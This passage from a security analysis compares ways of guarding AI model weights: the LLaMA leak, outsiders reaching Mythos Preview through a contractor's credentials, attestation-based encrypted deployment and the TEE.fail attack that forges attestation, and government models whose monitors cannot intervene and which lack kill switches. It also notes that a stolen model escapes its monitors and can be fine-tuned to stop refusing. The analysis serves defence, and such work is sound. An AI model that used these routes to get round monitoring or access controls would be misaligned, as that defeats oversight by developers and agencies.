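| What the outsiders kept | The weights | Whatever the model had written for them |

The first row is a little unfair to Anthropic because it measures the time until somebody posted LLaMA's weights publicly, but only until the first known unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. An approved researcher could have given LLaMA to a friend on the first day without anyone finding out.

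Anthropic's ability to log requests did not help it much at first. The group seems to have gone unnoticed for two weeks. Anthropic should have been able to spot intruders in such a small programme, since it can "log and track model use", as the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik pointed out in a Verge article reposted in Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. But the group used a contractor's credentials, and there is no reason for a system that detects hacking attempts to flag a request for a website.

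The logs would have been more useful afterwards. If Anthropic had kept the group's requests, it could have checked whether the group had really avoided cybersecurity tasks.

Closing an account doesn't erase what the user has already obtained, which matters a great deal when the model finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in at most eight weeks, or about 25 per partner per week. At that rate, two weeks of unnoticed use would yield about 50 flaws. A few hobbyists without the partners' budgets or staff would probably have found far fewer, but even one working exploit for a popular browser could do a lot of damage. Outsiders can also train an imitation on a model's answers. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation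 Attacks* (2026).

People can share or sell an account as easily as a file. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes networks that resell access to Anthropic's ordinary Claude models, partly by using stolen credentials. A restricted model would presumably attract the same trade. A developer that hosts its model can cancel only the accounts it catches, so it has to keep looking for them.

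### Switching a model off

A developer that keeps the weights can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Outlook Business reported that the company had about 90 minutes to do so.

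A company that hosts its own model can switch it off for everyone without knowing who is using it. This is true even of a model as widely used as Fable 5, which by Anthropic's account had reached hundreds of millions of people. Meta could not have recalled LLaMA even from the few thousand researchers it had approved. But to remove only the unauthorized users, a host has to find them first, and in April they were apparently found only because of a reporter.

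A host can also decide access customer by customer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos had kept access to Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing, but Anthropic then told the agency it would not get access.

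This makes hosted access risky for anyone who depends on it, because the host, or a government the customer can't influence, can cut off a model overnight. A researcher with a copy of LLaMA did not face this risk. The US lifted its order on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers had gone without the two models for more than two weeks.

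### What users give up

Researchers lose the most, since they can't freely inspect or retrain a hosted model. A host can offer some of this as a service, for example by fine-tuning a model on data a customer sends. Stanford's team could probably have made something like Alpaca that way. But Gerganov could not have built llama.cpp around a hosted model, because the project depended on storing and running the weights differently. The host also decides which experiments are possible, and it may not welcome those that could embarrass it.

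Users also have to trust the host with their data. A company that uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its software sends the code to Anthropic before any flaws are fixed. A hospital or law firm may have legal duties that make it hard to send its files to anyone else.

The host's logs help it catch intruders because they record what users do, which also worries customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). It admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers".

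By September the company had a partial answer. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors use without retaining the data, which limits what an intruder or a court could later obtain from the host. But the customer's requests still pass through the host's machines, and if the monitor misses something, investigators will have less to examine.

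### Encrypted weights on the customer's own machines

As a middle course, developers can let the weights run on the customer's premises but keep them encrypted everywhere except inside protected hardware. The customer's data can stay on site, and the customer's staff never see a usable copy of the weights. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, on Nvidia processors with this kind of protection.

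The protected hardware is a processor that keeps part of its memory off limits to every other program, including the operating system and the administrator who runs it. Before the developer lets such a machine decrypt the weights, it needs proof that the machine is genuine and is running the right software. This proof is called attestation. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file, but keeps the decryption key on its own server.
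2. When the customer's machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads, including the program that will run the model.
3. The processor puts these hashes in a report, together with a random number that the developer has just sent, and signs it with a secret key that belongs to that chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The developer's server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved.
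5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can read.

If an administrator changes the program to save the decrypted weights, the program's hash changes and the developer's server won't send the key. Somebody who steals the disk that stores the encrypted weights, or copies the file to a home computer, gets only encrypted data. Either the hash check or the encryption would have stopped a leak like LLaMA's, where anyone who could open a folder could copy a working model.

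The hardware is much less reliable against somebody who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device built from less than $1,000 of parts between a server's processor and its memory, and observed the encrypted traffic. They used this traffic to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including some that Intel machines use for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can sign a false report that makes an unprotected machine look protected. The developer's server would then send the decryption key to that machine.

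Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable in a cloud company's guarded data centre, because customers never touch the machines. But it is a serious gap when the customer owns the building, since a dishonest employee there may have unsupervised access to the server for a whole weekend.

Attestation also can't prove that the approved software is free of bugs. An attacker who finds a flaw in the program that runs the model may be able to extract the weights even though the program's hash is correct.

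Encryption would not have stopped the Discord group either, because they could send requests with a contractor's credentials and did not need the weights. If the model ran on a customer's premises, the developer might never see such requests, because the logs would belong to the customer.

The developer keeps some ability to end access, because it can make each decryption key expire after, say, a week and refuse to renew it. But the customer's machine has to contact the developer for each renewal, which a closed network doesn't allow. If the customer holds the keys on site instead, the developer has to rely on the customer to stop using the model.

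A customer can also save the encrypted copy, and if somebody breaks that generation of hardware years later, they may be able to recover the key and decrypt the file. A developer can replace weak hardware in its own data centre, but it can't be sure of deleting every encrypted copy it has sent out.

This arrangement gives researchers little more freedom than ordinary hosting. They can do only what the approved program allows, since any change to it alters the hash. A developer could approve a program with tools for fine-tuning or inspecting the model's internal calculations, but each extra tool gives an attacker another possible way to extract the weights.

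### What RAND advised, and what developers have done

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers might steal a model and how developers could stop them. It identified 38 kinds of attack, from bribing an employee to tapping the hardware, and set out five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

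Several of its most urgent recommendations concern the number of copies and people:

- Developers should keep all copies of the weights on a small number of systems where they control and monitor access.
- They should reduce the number of people who have permission to read the weights.
- They should harden the interfaces through which staff and customers use a model, so that nobody can extract the weights that way.
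- They should run programmes to detect dishonest or compromised insiders.
- They should use protected hardware of the kind described above, so that the weights remain encrypted while the model is running.

Each approval under Meta's LLaMA programme created another copy of the weights on a system that Meta neither controlled nor monitored. A developer that hosts its model can add users without giving them copies. Glasswing, for example, could grow from 50 organisations to 200 without Anthropic sending any of them the weights.

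RAND also proposed limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. This works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. If Meta had kept the full LLaMA set behind a connection limited to 1 MB/s, copying it would have taken 65 hours instead of about 20 minutes, giving a security team much more time to notice. Newer models are usually larger, so copying them would take even longer.

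The leading American developers have adopted parts of this advice. OpenAI had already said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, and gave others access to its most capable models through an API, VentureBeat reported. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework to describe how well it should protect models with dangerous abilities.

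A later RAND report covers how to protect AI companies' research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND judged that most leading developers might already be following the practices it recommends at its lower security levels. Outsiders can hardly be more certain than that, because companies describe their controls in general terms and rarely disclose how many copies of a model exist or how many employees can read one.

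## What carries over to permissive models built for governments?

Some US agencies use permissive variants, versions of a commercial model that refuse fewer requests than the public one. The developer has to rely on an access list, as Meta did with LLaMA, but the list consists of agencies and defence contractors instead of university researchers. Most of their employees use the model over a network and never receive its weights, so an exact repeat of the LLaMA leak is unlikely. The developer still depends on people it hasn't vetted, and someone who stole a government model would have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

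### How agencies get the models

Refusals that suit the general public can obstruct legitimate government work. Health agency staff may routinely ask questions about a dangerous virus that would be alarming from an anonymous account. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court issued the order in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of Defense and other agencies.

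Anthropic built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. They "refuse less when engaging with classified information", according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, and only people who work in classified environments can use them. The Defense Department began using them in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic says one partner, the data-analysis company Palantir, has built Claude into software for classified networks.

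Anthropic does not run the machines these systems use. It offers Claude Gov for classified environments on Amazon's cloud (*Claude for government*). AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* summarises an Anthropic employee's declaration about a contractor-managed system that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. The weights in that system are on machines the contractor manages. It is unclear whether anyone at the contractor or the agency can open the weights as a file.

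Anthropic can't watch how the Defense Department uses Claude Gov either. A court found that a monitor gives prompts a risk score, but that Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Claude Gov works like any hosted model for its users, but Anthropic lacks most of the control that hosting normally provides.

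Anthropic did not say how many agencies had access when it announced Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. That figure covers every version, so the number with a permissive variant could be far smaller.

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to run models on the Defense Department's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards and keeps security-cleared employees involved. The company promised not to supply "guardrails off" models. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

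Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI loosened its model's refusals for the Pentagon. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published contract text calling for "minimal refusal rates". Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had requested only final contracts. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the text came from the signed version, but withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. The text is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a more permissive model, but not that it got one. OpenAI's public promise of guardrails doesn't settle the matter, because a model can refuse less often and still have them.

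Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine, according to OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration*. The model's weights must therefore be on Venado, though laboratory staff may not be able to read them. Los Alamos uses the model's ordinary commercial name, which suggests that this version is close to the public one, though it could still refuse fewer requests.

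Google Cloud says its encrypted Gemini installations can run on the customer's premises with or without an outside connection. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* reports that the machine shuts down if someone tampers with it and then has to go back to a supplier. That description comes from a supplier, which has an interest in reassuring buyers.

The platform for these installations has been authorised for Secret data since May 2025, according to Palmer (2025), a Google vice president. But authorisation doesn't show that any agency was running Gemini on it. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* reported that negotiations over classified use were still under way in 2026. In May 2026 the War Department named Google among eight companies that had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks. It is unclear how many agencies have a disconnected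 Gemini, or whether Google lets it refuse fewer requests for them.

Meta does not restrict its Llama models in this way. In November 2024 it exempted US defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use, according to Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*. Meta's president of global affairs announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). These users can hold the weights and train away the refusals themselves, but so can everyone else. The released models are already public, so they cannot leak. But an agency that fine-tunes Llama on its own files creates a new model that can leak, and Meta has no part in protecting it.

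| Deployment | Are refusals looser? | Where are the weights? | Who is served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Yes, at least for classified material | On partners' or contractors' systems | National security agencies, number not announced |
| OpenAI's classified cloud | Accounts conflict | In a cloud where OpenAI runs the safeguards | Defense Department, except intelligence agencies such as the NSA |
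| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Unclear | On Los Alamos's supercomputer | Three laboratories |
| Disconnected Gemini | Unclear | On the customer's site, in protected hardware | Number unclear |
| Llama | Users can loosen them | With anyone who downloads them | More than a dozen US agencies and contractors in 2024, according to NDTV, and the public |

### Which permissions would a thief get?

The court described three protections in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs monitors that can intervene during use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov is more permissive in all three respects. It refuses less, its monitor can't intervene, and as of January 2026 the Defense Department's policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal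 autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

Of these three layers, only the training is in the weights. Someone who stole either the commercial Claude or the government model would escape the monitors and could ignore the policy, so the government's looser versions of those would not help the thief. Looser training would, because the stolen model would already comply with more requests.

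A permissive variant may be only modestly more useful to a skilled thief than the commercial model, which the thief could fine-tune to stop refusing. The variant saves that work and avoids any damage a clumsy attempt might do to the model. It would matter more to people who downloaded a leaked copy and didn't know how to alter it, although one competent person could fine-tune the commercial model and share the result with them.

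Looser refusals matter more when an outsider gets hold of an account than when they get the weights, because they can't retrain a hosted model and have to work within its limits. A stolen password for a permissive variant immediately gives them the same freedom as the agency, while one for the public version leaves them facing its ordinary refusals and monitors. A developer that loosens a hosted model therefore has a strong reason to tighten control of accounts at the same time.

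A government variant could also contain information that the public model lacks. Anthropic advertises that Claude Gov better understands defence documents and languages important to national security. If a developer trained a variant on an agency's secret files, a thief might be able to extract parts of those files, which fine-tuning the public model would not reveal.

### Where the comparison with LLaMA is weak

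The largest difference from LLaMA is the number of copies of the weights. Meta sent them to every researcher it approved, but three laboratories share one installation on Venado, and a single cloud service can serve hundreds of agencies. Adding a thousand users to such a service may hardly change the risk of losing the weights.

Classified networks also block the route the LLaMA leak took. An employee on an air-gapped network can't upload a torrent or post a download link in a public forum. They would have to carry the weights out on a physical device, and secure sites generally restrict those. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so they would also need a device with enough storage and time to copy the file.

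People with access to a government model have usually passed a background investigation, and they have more to lose than a LLaMA recipient did. Americans who pass secret defence information to outsiders can go to prison for many years. That may not apply to the weights of a commercial model, which might not count as defence secrets just because an agency runs them on a secret network. But stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, and a developer that keeps its weights encrypted or behind a cloud service would have a much better claim to trade secret protection than Meta had.

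Clearances and penalties don't stop everyone from leaking. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance when he shared classified documents with online friends on Discord. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. His motive seems closer to a hobbyist's showing off than to spying. But he could transcribe or photograph documents a page at a time, and nobody can copy billions of weights that way. The technical barriers to copying a model probably add more protection than the clearances do.

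### Where the comparison holds

A list of agencies leaves out many of the people who can access a government model. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform for unclassified work, had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026, including contractors, according to the department. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined Gemini there in August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department plans to offer the platform to more than 3 million people. GenAI.mil's users can only send requests, so this access doesn't let them copy the weights, but someone else could use their accounts.

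The companies that deliver a model add administrators who may have deeper access. A Claude Gov deployment can involve Anthropic, a cloud company, a software company such as Palantir, and the agency. Google also sells disconnected Gemini installations through other firms, including Cirrascale. A developer may know which agencies it has approved but not who maintains the servers at each site.

Contractors were also the weak point when outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since widened public agencies' access to such models, offering Mythos 5.2, its most advanced cybersecurity model, to US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud from late November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), an account owner or administrator applies for the team, and US citizens operate the infrastructure. If administrators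 can then add colleagues themselves, Anthropic depends on each agency to judge which individuals should have access, much as Meta depended on universities to look after their copies of LLaMA.

Government vetting fills part of that gap. The court noted that the Defense Department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance. A developer can reasonably trust such a process more than a Google form. But background investigators mostly look for things like debts, foreign contacts and criminal records, and are less likely to find out that a reliable systems administrator believes all AI models should be free.

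As with LLaMA, a single failure is enough to leak the weights, such as a contractor leaving a readable copy on the wrong server, even if fifty-nine agencies handle their copies carefully.

### Should a developer be able to switch off a government's model?

A developer has a better chance of stopping misuse if it can see requests and withdraw access, but agencies don't want leak protection that lets a supplier disable their tools during a war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other vendors would never have "any veto power over" the department.

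After Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining prohibitions, the government declared it a supply chain risk, partly on the grounds that Anthropic might have a hidden way into its models after deployment. The government later retreated from that claim, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The court ruled in August 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully. Anthropic's lack of control helped its case, but it would be a handicap if someone stole the model, because Anthropic could neither search the logs nor shut the system down.

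Agencies have reason to worry about losing access to a model, since Anthropic's customers abruptly lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's classified agreement keeps the developer more involved than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI runs the safeguards and can update them. That makes it easier to respond to misuse, but the agency must accept OpenAI's continuing presence in its systems.

When the developer can't switch a model off, the customer has to remove it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, although the Pentagon allowed itself up to six months. By 10 September, about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified use had moved to other suppliers, according to an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Moving users to another model doesn't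 by itself delete the old model's weights, and a developer without access can't check that the agency has erased them.

### A thief who keeps quiet

People noticed the LLaMA leak within hours because the leaker posted the files in public. A foreign intelligence service that stole a permissive model would want to keep using it in secret, so that the developer didn't improve its security and investigators didn't look for the person who helped. A criminal group would be almost as discreet, unless it wanted to sell access or demand a ransom.

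The absence of a public leak is weaker evidence of safety for a government model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone copies a model in a given year. If the likely thief is a hobbyist whose leak has a 95 percent chance of becoming public, a year with no public sign of a leak lowers the chance that a theft took place to about 0.6 percent. If the likely thief is a state whose theft has only a 5 percent chance of becoming public, the same year lowers it only to about 9.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results comes entirely from what the thief does after the theft, not from how good the agency's security is.

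Government secrecy makes detection even harder. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) needed a lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. If an agency discovered a theft on a classified network, it might classify the incident too. Outsiders would then learn nothing, and even the developer might hear about it late.

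A fingerprint in the weights wouldn't solve this, because investigators would have no stolen copy to examine. The agency or its contractor would have to catch the theft in progress, for example by noticing unusual copying. A monitor that scores prompts for harmful requests, like the one in Claude Gov, wouldn't necessarily detect somebody copying files.

A quiet theft does less damage than a public leak in one respect, since one organisation gets the model instead of thousands of people. But if the model can find software flaws or help plan an attack, that organisation may be the one the developer most wanted to exclude. A state with strong AI developers of its own would gain less, perhaps only some months of progress.

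### One permissive variant delivered in three ways

Suppose a developer gives a permissive variant to 60 agencies and contractors. At each one, 20 administrators maintain the system and 500 other employees send it requests. A dishonest employee at one contractor wants to pass the model to an outsider.

| | Plain file | Encrypted installation | Hosted by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the employee take? | The complete working model | Encrypted weights, the model's answers and use of an account | The model's answers and use of an account |
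| Who might notice? | The contractor, if it monitors copying | The contractor, and the developer if the machine is connected | The developer and possibly the contractor |
| What could the developer revoke? | Future updates | Decryption keys, if the machine is connected | The account, the contractor's access or the whole model |

If the weights are stored as a plain file, an administrator can copy them to a drive, and the outsider can run them anywhere. The copy keeps the model's looser refusals. The contractor might notice if it records who copies large files, but the developer would probably learn of the theft only if the weights appeared in public. A fingerprint might then show which of the 60 copies had leaked, and the developer could stop sending that contractor new versions, but it couldn't get the model back. An ordinary employee who can only send requests is less dangerous, as long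 as the contractor has set the file permissions correctly.

With an encrypted installation, the same administrator gets a file that is useless without the key. Attestation makes it hard to trick the developer's server into supplying the key, though an administrator with technical skill and time alone with the hardware might still manage it. If the machine is connected, the developer may see a failed check and can refuse to renew the key. On a closed network, only the contractor can see what is happening, and somebody has to visit the site to shut the system down. The employee can also let the outsider send requests through a valid account instead of copying the weights.

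With hosted access, neither the administrator nor anyone else at the contractor has weights to steal. The employee can still share a password or pass on answers, such as a list of software flaws the model has found. The developer can record every request and close the account within minutes of discovering the misuse, but discovery may take weeks if the requests look like normal work, and the developer can't take back answers the model has already given. The developer's staff also remain a risk because they look after the machines that store the weights.

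Under the invented leak rates used earlier for 100 institutions, 60 unencrypted files would have roughly a 16 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. If encryption stopped nine out of ten of those leaks, the risk would fall to about 2 percent. A developer that hosted the model from two copies, with 20 administrators for each, would face a risk of about 0.6 percent.

Accounts are very different because the 60 institutions have 30,000 ordinary users between them. If one in 10,000 lent or sold their access each year, the developer should expect about three cases a year, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. Hosting the model doesn't reduce the expected number of cases, but it gives the developer a way to find those accounts and close them.

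That advantage depends on who hosts the model. If a contractor runs it on a classified network and the developer can't read the logs, as with Claude Gov, the contractor and the agency have to notice misuse and stop it. The developer would have kept the weights out of 60 separate buildings, but it would know little more about how people used the model than Meta knew about LLaMA's users.
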